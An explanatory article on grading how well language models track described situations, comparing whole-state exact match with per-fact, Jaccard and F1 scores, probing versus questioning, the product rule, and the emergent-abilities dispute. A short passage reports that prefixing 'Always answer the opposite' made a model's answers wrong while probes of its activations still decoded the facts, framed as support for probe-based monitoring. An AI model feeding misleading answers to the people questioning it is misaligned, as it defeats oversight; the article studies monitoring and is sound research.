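# Strict and partial-credit scoring of whether a language model represents a situation

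## Situations, facts and ways of scoring them

Strict scoring and partial credit are two ways of grading how well a language model keeps track of the situation a text describes, such as where people are, which containers hold which objects, and what changes when somebody picks something up. A model may get some of these facts right and others wrong. Strict scoring gives credit for a group of facts only if every fact in the group is right, while partial credit is proportional to how much of the group is right. The same model can therefore score well on partial credit and badly on strict scoring, which matters to anyone relying on information decoded from the model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, for example, want to monitor models by decoding what they represent about their input.

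### Situations, information states and closed worlds

An entity is anything the text can single out, such as a person, a key, a chest or a room. A fact is one atomic proposition about entities. Some facts give a property of one entity, such as locked(door), and others give a relation between two, such as in(key, chest). A situation (or state) is a complete specification of the properties and relations of every entity in a small world at one moment. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses this definition for its probing study. "Complete" means that a situation determines whether each fact one could state is true, including negative ones, such as that the key is not in the garage.

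Experimenters need a finite list of facts, so they work in a closed world, a fixed set of entities, properties and relations from which they can write out every candidate fact in advance. Feng and colleagues built theirs from lists of names, countries, occupations and foods, with three relations (lives in, works as, likes to eat). Each text describes two people, so six facts are true. The lists hold between 14 and 60 values each, so many more candidate facts are false.

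In logic, the closed-world assumption is that anything not known to be true is false. Graders need this assumption whenever a model's output is a list of true facts, because the list gives no truth value for anything it omits.

Real texts usually leave some facts open. For example, "Ana is in the kitchen" does not settle where Ben is. An information state is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A fact is true in an information state if it holds in every situation in the set, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in some but not others. Each new sentence changes the set, sometimes settling facts about entities the sentence doesn't mention. In an example from Li and colleagues, the only thing in the chest is an old key, so the apple is not in the chest, but whether anyone has eaten the apple remains unknown. If a text settles every fact, its information state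 contains one situation and no fact is unknown.

### Asking the model and probing it

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares the two standard ways to find out which facts a model has right, asking and probing. Researchers can ask the model a question ("Where is Ana?") and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Probing uses the model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word or piece of a word as the model processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact off these numbers. Researchers take many texts whose situations they know, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the others.

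Questioning a model and probing it can give very different results on the same text. Feng and colleagues tried both methods on Tulu-2-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters. On simple template texts, questioning recovered all six facts in 100% of cases and probing in 97%. When they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of each text, questioning recovered all six in only 7% of cases, while probing still did so in 98%.

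Answers can mislead even without such interference. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answers YES, so its accuracy is 50%. Yet the gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO, with no probe or training, ranked valid cases above invalid ones with a score of 0.887. *Legible Failures* (2026) examines only trials where the model answered incorrectly. Across the 14 models with enough failures to measure, probes beat the baseline by about 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 10 to 30. Some of the information was therefore present but unused, though the size of the effect is fairly uncertain.

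Even so, a probe's score does not settle what a model represents, partly because the probe is trained on examples of the task and the model is not. Liu and colleagues tested models on general knowledge rather than situations. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, while a probe was right 71.0% of the time. But when they fine-tuned another model, GPT2-XL, on question-and-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than a probe of the original GPT2-XL on two of three datasets. Some of a probe's lead may therefore come from its training examples.

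A probe's errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the reported accuracy depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed a small model for the state of an Othello board, with each square labelled black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, reached only about 75% on those labels, while more flexible ones reached 98.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move. A linear probe on the same model then reached 99.6%, because the model encodes whether a piece belongs to the player to move rather than its colour.

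Probes can also overstate how well a model represents a situation. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, decoded the locations of objects in short stories from the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time. A decoder that read the whole story, predicted people's locations and object holders separately and combined them by a fixed rule was right 99.6% of the time. A control experiment suggests that the higher figure does not settle how well the model represents the stories. A somewhat simpler decoder of the same family scored 98.1% on the model's activations and 98.5% on raw word embeddings from the current sentence. Those embeddings contain no information about earlier sentences, so the decoder could evidently track the objects by itself.

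One remedy, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores well on both is probably memorising. The subtraction helps when a probe is too strong, but not when it tests for the wrong feature, as in the Othello experiments.

Some low probe scores do seem to reflect what the model represents, however. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B texts about objects in seven boxes and probed its activations at the last word before the answer. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), while probes for the contents of the box being asked about came near 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Both kinds of probe used the same activations, so a bad choice of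 layer or word is unlikely to explain the low scores, though a nonlinear probe might find more.

### The scores

Whichever method supplies the answers, the grader ends up comparing two sets. Let $T$ be the set of facts that are true in the situation and $P$ the set that the model or probe gives as true, both taken from the $N$ candidate facts of the closed world. Write TP for the number of facts in both sets, FP for those only in $P$ (false additions), FN for those only in $T$ (misses), and TN for those in neither (correct rejections). The scores are then:

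- Whole-state exact match: the share of situations in which $P = T$, so that every fact is right.
- Per-entity exact match: the share of entities, or entity pairs, for which every fact is right.
- Per-fact accuracy: $(TP + TN)/N$, the share of candidate facts with the correct label, true and false ones alike.
- Jaccard index: $|P \cap T| / |P \cup T|$, which equals $TP/(TP + FP + FN)$.
- Precision: $TP/(TP + FP)$, the share of the facts given as true that are true.
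- Recall: $TP/(TP + FN)$, the share of the true facts that the model or probe found.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$.

Whole-state exact match gives no partial credit. Per-entity exact match is strict within each entity but gives partial credit across entities. The other measures give partial credit for individual facts. For any single situation, F1 and the Jaccard index $J$ are related by $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, so each can be computed from the other and they always rank two answers the same way.

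The scores come from multi-label classification, where one example can have several labels at once. With $m$ labels there are $2^m$ possible combinations (Rocha, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains*), and an exact match requires predicting the right one. The terms can confuse people who read both literatures, because in multi-label work "accuracy" often means the Jaccard index, "subset accuracy" means whole-state exact match, and "Hamming loss" is one minus per-fact accuracy.

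When facts can be unknown as well as true or false, per-fact accuracy is still the share of candidates labelled correctly. The Jaccard index, precision, recall and F1 depend only on the facts given as true, so confusing "false" with "unknown" does not lower a model's score on them.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana is in the kitchen and holds the key, while Ben is in the garage and holds the torch. This closed world has two people, two rooms and two objects. There are eight candidate facts, four about location and four about possession, and four of the eight are true.

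Model A swaps who holds what, placing Ana in the kitchen with the torch and Ben in the garage with the key. It identifies all the right people, rooms and objects but fails at binding, which is assigning each property or object to the right entity. Model B puts Ana in the garage but gets everything else right.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Per-entity exact match (people) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
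| Per-fact accuracy | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Jaccard index | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall (true facts found) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Locations right | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Possessions right | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Both models get a strict score of zero, so that score does not distinguish them. B is better on the other overall scores, but its margin varies from 0.25 on per-fact accuracy and F1 to about 0.27 on the Jaccard index and 0.5 on per-entity exact match. On locations alone, A is better because it gets them all right and B gets only half.

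Precision and recall are equal here only because each model assigns exactly one room and one object to each person, so every mistake adds a false fact and omits a true one. A model that output only in(Ana, kitchen) would have perfect precision and a recall of 1/4. Its per-fact accuracy would be 5/8, higher than Model A's, because each of the four false facts it left out counts as correct.

The per-entity row depends on which things count as entities. If only the people count, Model B scores 1 of 2. If the key and the torch also count, it scores 3 of 4, because it assigns both to the right holder. Grouping the facts by entity pair instead (Ana and the kitchen, Ben and the key, and so on) leaves one candidate fact per pair, so the score equals per-fact accuracy.

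A predictor can score 3 out of 4 without any access to the current situation. Suppose the text began with both people in the garage, Ana holding the key and Ben the torch, and then Ana walked to the kitchen. A predictor that always says nothing has changed would give exactly Model B's answer. This predictor is a trivial baseline, and partial credit means little until we subtract the baseline's score. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), later work traced most of the accuracy in an influential early probing study to trivial cases.

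Model B gets most of the facts right, half of the people and none of the whole situations, and it may not have tracked anything. Model A gets every person's location right and every possession wrong. Which of these scores, if any, justifies saying that "the model represents this situation"?

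## How whole-state scores depend on per-fact scores

A model that gets 95% of facts right might get 95%, 36% or none of the whole situations right, depending on how many facts each situation contains and whether the model's mistakes tend to fall in the same situations.

### The product rule

Suppose a situation contains $n$ facts and a model gets each of them right with probability $p$. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that a mistake about the key makes a mistake about the torch neither more nor less likely. The expected whole-state score $S$ is then

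$$S = p^n$$

With 20 facts and $p = 0.95$, this gives $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

| Per-fact accuracy | 5 facts | 20 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

When errors are rare, $p^n$ is close to $e^{-n(1-p)}$, where $n(1-p)$ is the expected number of mistakes per situation. Twenty facts at 0.95 and a hundred facts at 0.99 both give one expected mistake, and their whole-state scores are nearly the same, at 0.36 and 0.37. To get nine in ten situations entirely right, a model must average about one mistake per ten situations, however many facts each situation has.

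The rule also gives per-fact accuracy when whole-state accuracy is known. Feng and colleagues' probes recovered all six facts in 97% of the simple template texts. If errors were independent and equally common for every fact, per-fact accuracy must have been about $0.97^{1/6} \approx 0.995$.

If some facts are harder than others, $S$ is the product of their separate accuracies, which is at most the average accuracy raised to the power $n$ and can be much lower. For example, a model that always gets 19 facts right and always gets the twentieth wrong has an average accuracy of 0.95 and a whole-state score of zero.

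### When errors are not independent

Without independence, the per-fact accuracies $p_1, \dots, p_n$ only confine the whole-state score to a range:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The upper limit holds because a situation cannot be entirely right unless its hardest fact is right. The lower limit holds because a situation is scored wrong only if at least one fact is wrong, and the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate error rates. With 20 facts that each score 0.95, the error rates add up to 1, so $S$ can be anything from 0 to 0.95.

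Suppose there are 20 situations of 20 facts each, and a model gets each fact wrong in exactly one situation. Its per-fact accuracy is 0.95, but $S$ can range from 0 to 0.95 depending on where the errors fall. If all 20 errors fall in the same situation, the other 19 are perfect and $S = 0.95$. If every situation has one error, $S = 0$.

Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, give a version of these limits that needs only the average per-fact score. They show that subset loss, which is one minus whole-state exact match, is at least the Hamming loss (the share of facts labelled wrongly) and at most $n$ times the Hamming loss. The upper limit on the loss is informative only when the expected number of mistakes per situation is well below one. With 20 facts, an average per-fact score of 0.99 puts the whole-state score between 0.80 and 0.99, but at an average of 0.95 the lower limit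 on the whole-state score is zero.

Errors that cluster in a few situations raise the whole-state score above $p^n$. Suppose nine situations in ten are easy, with a per-fact accuracy of 0.99, and one in ten is hard, with an accuracy of 0.59. The average is still 0.95. If errors are independent within each situation, the model gets 74% of situations entirely right instead of 36%, because the hard situations contain most of the mistakes. Differences in difficulty between situations always raise the score, whereas differences between facts lower it, as in the example of the fact that is always wrong.

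The closed world itself produces clusters too. In the example of Ana and Ben, the eight candidate facts come down to four choices, a room and an object for each person, so every mistake costs two facts. With four independent choices at 0.95 the whole-state score is 0.81, while naively applying the product rule to eight facts would predict 0.66. (If the two people can't hold the same object, the possessions come down to a single choice, which leaves three choices in all and a score of 0.86.)

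One can summarise the clustering in a single number by asking how many independent units would produce the observed scores:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln S}{\ln q}$$

Here $q$ is the score for one unit, which can be a fact or an entity. The effective number of units is usually calculated as the logarithm of the whole-state score divided by the logarithm of the per-entity score. With $q = 0.95$, a whole-state score of 0.36 gives 20 effective units, 0.74 gives about 6, and 0.95 gives 1. A value below the actual number of units means that errors cluster, while a higher value means that errors are more spread out than they would be by chance or that some units are much harder than others. Readers can calculate this value for any real probe with both scores published.

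The effective number is unstable when $q$ is close to 1. For a whole-state score of 0.82, it is about 20 if $q$ is 0.99 and about 10 if $q$ is 0.98, and a modest test set may not distinguish these two values of $q$. If the model never gets a whole situation right, the effective number is infinite. An effective number of 6 does not mean that the model stores the situation in six pieces, because the mixture of easy and hard situations above also has an effective number of 6, and nothing in it groups the facts.

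### Situations of different sizes

Because $S$ shrinks as $n$ grows, whole-state scores from situations of different sizes are not comparable. Suppose one model scores 0.60 on stories with five facts and another scores 0.40 on stories with twenty. Under the product rule, the first model's per-fact accuracy is about 0.90 and the second's is about 0.955. The second model therefore makes fewer than half as many mistakes per fact, despite its lower whole-state score.

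The score from guessing also falls as the number of facts grows. Random yes-or-no guesses get all five facts right about 3% of the time, and all twenty right about once in a million attempts. A whole-state score of 0.36 on twenty facts is therefore far above chance, though it may look like failure.

Taking the $n$th root of the whole-state score corrects for the number of facts only if errors are independent. Even then, the root could be lower on long stories either because the extra facts are harder or because the model gets worse at all the facts, and we can't determine which from the whole-state score.

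The size of the state can also distort per-fact accuracy. If an experimenter adds 20 facts that never change to a state of 20 facts, the model always gets the new ones right, so per-fact accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.975 even though the model hasn't improved. The whole-state score stays at 0.36.

### The best answer under each score

When a model or a probe is uncertain, the best answer under one score can be a poor answer under the other.

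Calling each fact true if its probability is above one half gives the highest expected per-fact accuracy. According to *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020), this works whether or not the facts depend on one another. The highest expected whole-state score comes from naming the single most probable situation, which cannot be found from the probabilities of the separate facts alone, according to *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013).

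Suppose a text establishes that exactly one of three boxes is empty, and each box is equally likely to be the empty one. Each box is full with probability 2/3, so the best answer for each box taken separately is that it is full. Together, these answers are always right about two boxes and wrong about one, and they describe a situation that the text rules out.

The alternative is to name a possible situation, such as box 1 being empty and the others full. This answer is entirely right a third of the time. Otherwise it is wrong about both box 1 and the empty box, so it gets one of the three facts right. The expected per-fact accuracy is $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac59$.

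| Answer | Per-fact accuracy | Whole-state exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All three boxes are full | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0 |
| Box 1 is empty, the others are full | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

With ten boxes, the impossible answer scores 0.90 per fact and a possible one averages 0.82, so adding facts raises the impossible answer's score. Using F1 does not fix the problem, because F1 depends on how the experimenter words the facts. With three boxes and candidate facts of the form full(box), the impossible answer gets an F1 of 0.80 and a possible one averages 0.67. If the form is empty(box) instead, the impossible answer lists no facts and gets 0, while a possible one averages 0.33.

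When researchers train a separate probe for each fact and take each probe's most likely label, they get the best answer for each fact separately. If the model is uncertain which box is empty and represents that uncertainty perfectly, the probes will still label all three boxes full, even though one is empty. An impossible combination of probe outputs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model represents the situation incoherently.

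The two methods give the same answer when one situation has a probability above one half, because each of its facts must then also have a probability above one half. They also agree if the facts are independent given the text.

In practice the conflict is often mild. Wu and Zhu start from the observation that, when there are few labels, algorithms trained for Hamming loss often do as well on whole-state exact match as algorithms trained for exact match directly, or better. Their explanation is a set of upper bounds on the error. For an algorithm trained on Hamming loss, the bound on whole-state error grows up to linearly with the number of labels, while for one trained on subset loss it grows with the square root. Training for exact match should then pay off mainly when there are many labels, and their experiments fit this. (The proofs cover a family of classifiers called kernel methods,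 and an upper bound need not track the actual error.)

Some scores fall between per-fact and whole-state scoring. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier et al., 2022) describes a family of losses with Hamming loss and subset loss as the two extremes. Per-entity exact match is a similar compromise.

### Sudden abilities

The product rule is also at the centre of a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. If per-fact accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 as models get larger, the whole-state score on 20 facts rises from 0.01 to 0.82. Someone who looked only at the whole-state score would see a model family that could not do the task at all and then, quite abruptly, could. (This is also why partial credit can serve as an early warning.)

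Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach some size and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the rise. They list dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. They warn that scoring long answers by exact match may make gradual improvement look sudden.

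Scoring only whole answers can make a model's improvement with size seem to accelerate when its accuracy on each part does not. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes figures from earlier work in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracies per digit are about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. On the original scores, the gain per doubling of model size is about three times as large between 13 and 175 billion parameters as between 6 and 13 billion. On the per-digit figures it is somewhat smaller, though the assumption that the digits are independent is crude.

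Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this reasoning into a general explanation. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as it grows. For a model with $M$ parameters, let the error per token (a word or piece of a word) be $(M/c)^{\alpha}$, with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

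$$p(M) = \exp\left(-(M/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. If the grader demands $L$ correct tokens, the expected score is about $p(M)^L$, which stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. If the grader instead counts the edits needed to correct the answer, the expected count is about $L(1 - p(M))$, and the improvement is gradual. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

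A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model with 0.80 accuracy per token gets about 1.2% of 20-token answers entirely right. On a 50-question test, it would score zero more than half the time and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact match, performance jumped on answers four or five digits long, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by edit distance. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the product rule predicts. However, four models give only a few points on a curve, and whether the curve is smooth is partly a visual judgement.

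Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at all of BIG-Bench. On hand-labelled data, apparent jumps occurred under only 4 of 39 metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps occurred under two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models when they replaced that grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

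Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, they used small transformers whose accuracy at classifying handwritten characters rose gradually with size. When the grader gave credit only if every character in a sequence was right, which is equivalent to whole-state exact match, the same models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that strict scoring can create an apparent jump, but not that every reported jump arose that way. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

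The explanation combines two mechanisms, the product rule and a threshold. A multiple-choice question has a single answer, so its score isn't lowered by multiplying many probabilities. Its score jumps because the model gets no credit until the correct option becomes more probable than the others. Per-fact accuracy has the same threshold for each fact, even though it gives partial credit across facts. If a model's probability for the key's true location rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while a wrong location stays at 0.45, per-fact accuracy doesn't change.

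### Replies to the metric explanation

Wei and colleagues had already tried other metrics in an appendix. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the correct answer rose with model size even among small models whose scores were flat, which supports the metric explanation. But when they rescored three written-answer tasks using all the metrics BIG-Bench offers, including several that give partial credit, the jump appeared on every metric.

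That result is weaker than it looks, because two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can behave much like exact match. Both measure overlap with a reference text, and Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU multiplies the overlap scores for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a zero in any of these makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to its reference can score 0 because it contains no run of four words. This objection does not apply to BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity that was also among the metrics.

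Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and plotted test performance against pre-training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) instead of model size. On most of the 12 datasets, performance improved from the start. On four, two of exam questions and two of maths word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. When they rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, the turning point remained.

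Du and colleagues' treatment of the Brier score shows why baselines matter. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an expected Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is an improvement in the metric but not in ability. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence that a model can answer some of the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves show this kind of improvement and that only the largest model beats the baseline, but they had to guess how the original scores were normalised.

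They make a similar point about using the probability of the correct answer alone. As models improve, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options can rise together, because the model is learning what an answer looks like. The model is choosing between the options only when their probabilities separate. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the two probabilities moved together and then diverged at roughly the model size at which accuracy rose.

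However, Du and colleagues found that performance is flat at first and then improves gradually. This contradicts the claim that continuous metrics always show steady progress from the beginning, but it doesn't show that models go from incompetence to competence in one step.

Berti and colleagues object to edit distance itself, arguing that it measures resemblance between strings more than skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one edit away and gets credit for three digits out of four, but it is wrong by 7,000. The objection is correct but incomplete. Random digits would match at least three of the four places less than 0.4% of the time, so a model that often produces such answers has learned something, though perhaps not addition. A model that places nine of ten objects correctly has likewise tracked something about the situation, but whether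 that is useful depends on whether anyone needs the location of the tenth.

They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some of their smoothest curves on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next looks modest, though most people would call it a jump. The complaint is fair for sharpness but less so for predictability, because if accuracy follows $p^L$, one can forecast the rise from the smaller models however steep it is.

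*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Adding the missing layer makes the problem solvable at that difficulty, whichever metric is used. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but not that they caused the jumps on BIG-Bench.

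### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not settled the question in favour of either side. Berti and colleagues describe several studies whose results pull in different directions.

Sun and Wang (2025) looked at thousands of models from public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The curves were continuous but often wavy, and on a few benchmarks performance declined among the largest models. Pooling many different models could blur a jump that occurs at a different size in each family, so this is better evidence about models overall than about any one family.

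Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions as either model size or the composition of the training data changed. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorised almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, which is continuous, so neither the product rule nor a threshold in the grading can account for them.

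Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that training one model per size can mislead, because the resulting curve may show a sudden jump or a steady climb depending on the random seed. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, varying only the seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. They also partly reset language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained them further with 80 seeds. These runs still split into two groups when scored with a continuous metric.

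Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent, because showing emergence requires finding a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and add that researchers have not yet checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against it.

Strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, and it probably explains many of the jumps in scores on exact-match tests with long answers. It does not explain the transitions that Gu and colleagues measured in the loss.

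The effective number of units offers a partial check on whole-state scores. Suppose that, on 20 facts, per-fact accuracy rises from 0.80 in a smaller model to 0.90 in a larger one from the same family. If the whole-state score rises from 0.01 to 0.12, the effective number stays at about 20 and the product rule accounts for the entire rise. If the whole-state score rises to 0.70 instead, the effective number falls to between 3 and 4. The larger model's errors are then much more clustered than the smaller model's, which the improvement in per-fact accuracy does not explain.

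## Probes that recover most entities but few whole states

Li and colleagues' 2021 study reports both a per-entity and a whole-state score for nearly every probe, so readers can compare the two on real activations. In short texts about beakers of coloured liquid, the best linear probe gave the correct state for three beakers in four, but got every beaker right in only one case in seven.

### Beakers and rooms

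The study covers two small models, BART-base with 139 million parameters and T5-base with 220 million. Each has an encoder, which turns a text into one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and a decoder, which generates new text from those vectors. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so its vector for an early token can reflect events described later.

The texts came from two sources, Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Every fact about the beakers can be determined from the text. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Some facts remain unknown because the player has not explored everything, and Li and colleagues trained a separate model to identify which facts were unknown.

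They fine-tuned BART and T5 to continue such texts, then froze the encoders and trained the probes. Each probe has three parts. The proposition embedder writes a candidate fact as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", runs it through the same encoder and averages the resulting vectors into one vector $f$. The localizer produces a second vector $e$ by averaging the encoder's vectors for the words where information about the entity ought to be. In Alchemy, these words are the description of the beaker's initial contents. In TextWorld, they are all mentions of the entity, or of both entities if the fact is a relation.

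The classifier combines the two vectors. In Alchemy it computes

$$f \cdot (We + b)$$

for every state the beaker could be in, labels the highest-scoring one true and labels the rest false. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the only things the researchers trained. In TextWorld, a similar formula gives each fact three scores, for true, false and unknown, and the highest one wins.

In Alchemy, it matters which words are probed, because the opening description of the second beaker is the same whatever happens to the beaker afterwards. If a linear probe can decode from the encoder's representation of those words that the beaker is now empty, the encoder has probably combined the description with a later instruction.

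### Probes and baselines under both scores

The table gives the percentage of entities (or entity pairs) and of whole states that each predictor got right.

| Predictor | Alchemy, per entity | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, per entity | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, not fine-tuned | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
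| BART, not fine-tuned | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned, not pre-trained | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| "Nothing has changed" | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent state, no language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

In TextWorld, a baseline that always names the most frequent state, without using a language model, is right for 81.8% of entities, while a probe of T5 is right for 96.9%. The gap is much wider for whole states, where the baseline gets 1.8% right and the T5 probe gets 53.8%.

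The strict score magnifies this difference but adds little information. For 20 independent units, the product rule predicts that per-entity accuracies of 0.818 and 0.969 give strict scores of 0.018 and 0.53, almost exactly what Li and colleagues measured. The per-entity error rates, 18.2% and 3.1%, already differ by a factor of about six, though this is easy to overlook when scores are reported as accuracies.

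The order of the baselines, however, depends on the score. In TextWorld, the "nothing has changed" baseline scores lower per entity than the most-frequent-state baseline but gets five times as many whole states right. It is entirely right whenever nothing has changed, while the most-frequent-state baseline makes at least one mistake in almost every state. Of the four controls at the bottom of the table, the strongest is the most frequent state if we score entities, the model without pre-training if we score whole states, and the network with random weights, at 87.2%, if we use F1 on the true facts. A researcher who wants to subtract a baseline therefore has to choose it separately for each score.

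One of the study's conclusions also depends on which score is used. Li and colleagues attribute the probes' success mainly to pre-training, the training on large text collections that comes before fine-tuning. The per-entity scores support this, since T5 loses only 1.4 points in Alchemy without fine-tuning, but its whole-state score falls from 14.3% to 4.3%. For BART, the whole-state score is 1.1% with pre-training alone and 1.5% with fine-tuning alone, so the model needs both to score much above zero. In TextWorld, pre-training matters more on either score.

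### Whether the errors are independent

T5's accuracy per beaker was 0.755, so with seven beakers the product rule predicts a whole-state score of $0.755^7 \approx 0.140$. The measured score was 0.143. For BART, the rule predicts $0.75^7 \approx 0.133$, but the measured score was only 0.076. The effective number of units is 6.9 for T5 and 9.0 for BART. The test set has 245 instruction sequences. Even if each had supplied only one situation, the sampling error would be about two percentage points, so BART's shortfall of 5.7 points is probably not chance.

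An error analysis of the BART probe suggests a reason. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that ended as they began and 44.6% of those that had changed. Nearly every instruction changes at least one beaker, so nearly every situation contains a hard case. On average about 2.6 of the seven beakers have changed, and multiplying the two accuracies accordingly gives

$$0.867^{4.4} \times 0.554^{2.6} \approx 0.11$$

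which closes part of the gap.

Differences in text length should have raised BART's whole-state score. Its error rate per beaker was 11.3% after one instruction, 24.7% after two, 30.4% after three and 33.4% after four. If errors were independent at each length, the short texts would raise the average whole-state score to about 0.18, so the measured 0.076 is further from independence than it first appears. BART's errors must be spread quite evenly across situations, with at least one in most of them. T5's close match to the product rule may come from two effects that cancel, rather than from independent errors.

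In TextWorld, the effective number of units is about 20 for T5 and 15 for BART. The actual number is probably much higher because pairs of entities also count as units, but the probe gets many of them right almost every time. The BART probe got every property right in 94.5% of states and every relation right in 49.6%. It got everything right in 48.7%, so nearly all the states it failed had at least one wrong relation.

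Error rates differ even more between kinds of fact. The probe mislabelled 11.8% of compass facts, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom, 6.2% of facts about what is on what, and 0.04% of facts about whether something is open. Li and colleagues suggest that compass facts are hard because the text rarely states them. A reader has to notice that the player went east and then, possibly many turns later, arrived in the kitchen. The layout of the rooms is fixed in these games, so many whole states probably counted as failures because the probe got the map wrong, even where it had followed every change correctly.

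### The same encoder with different probes

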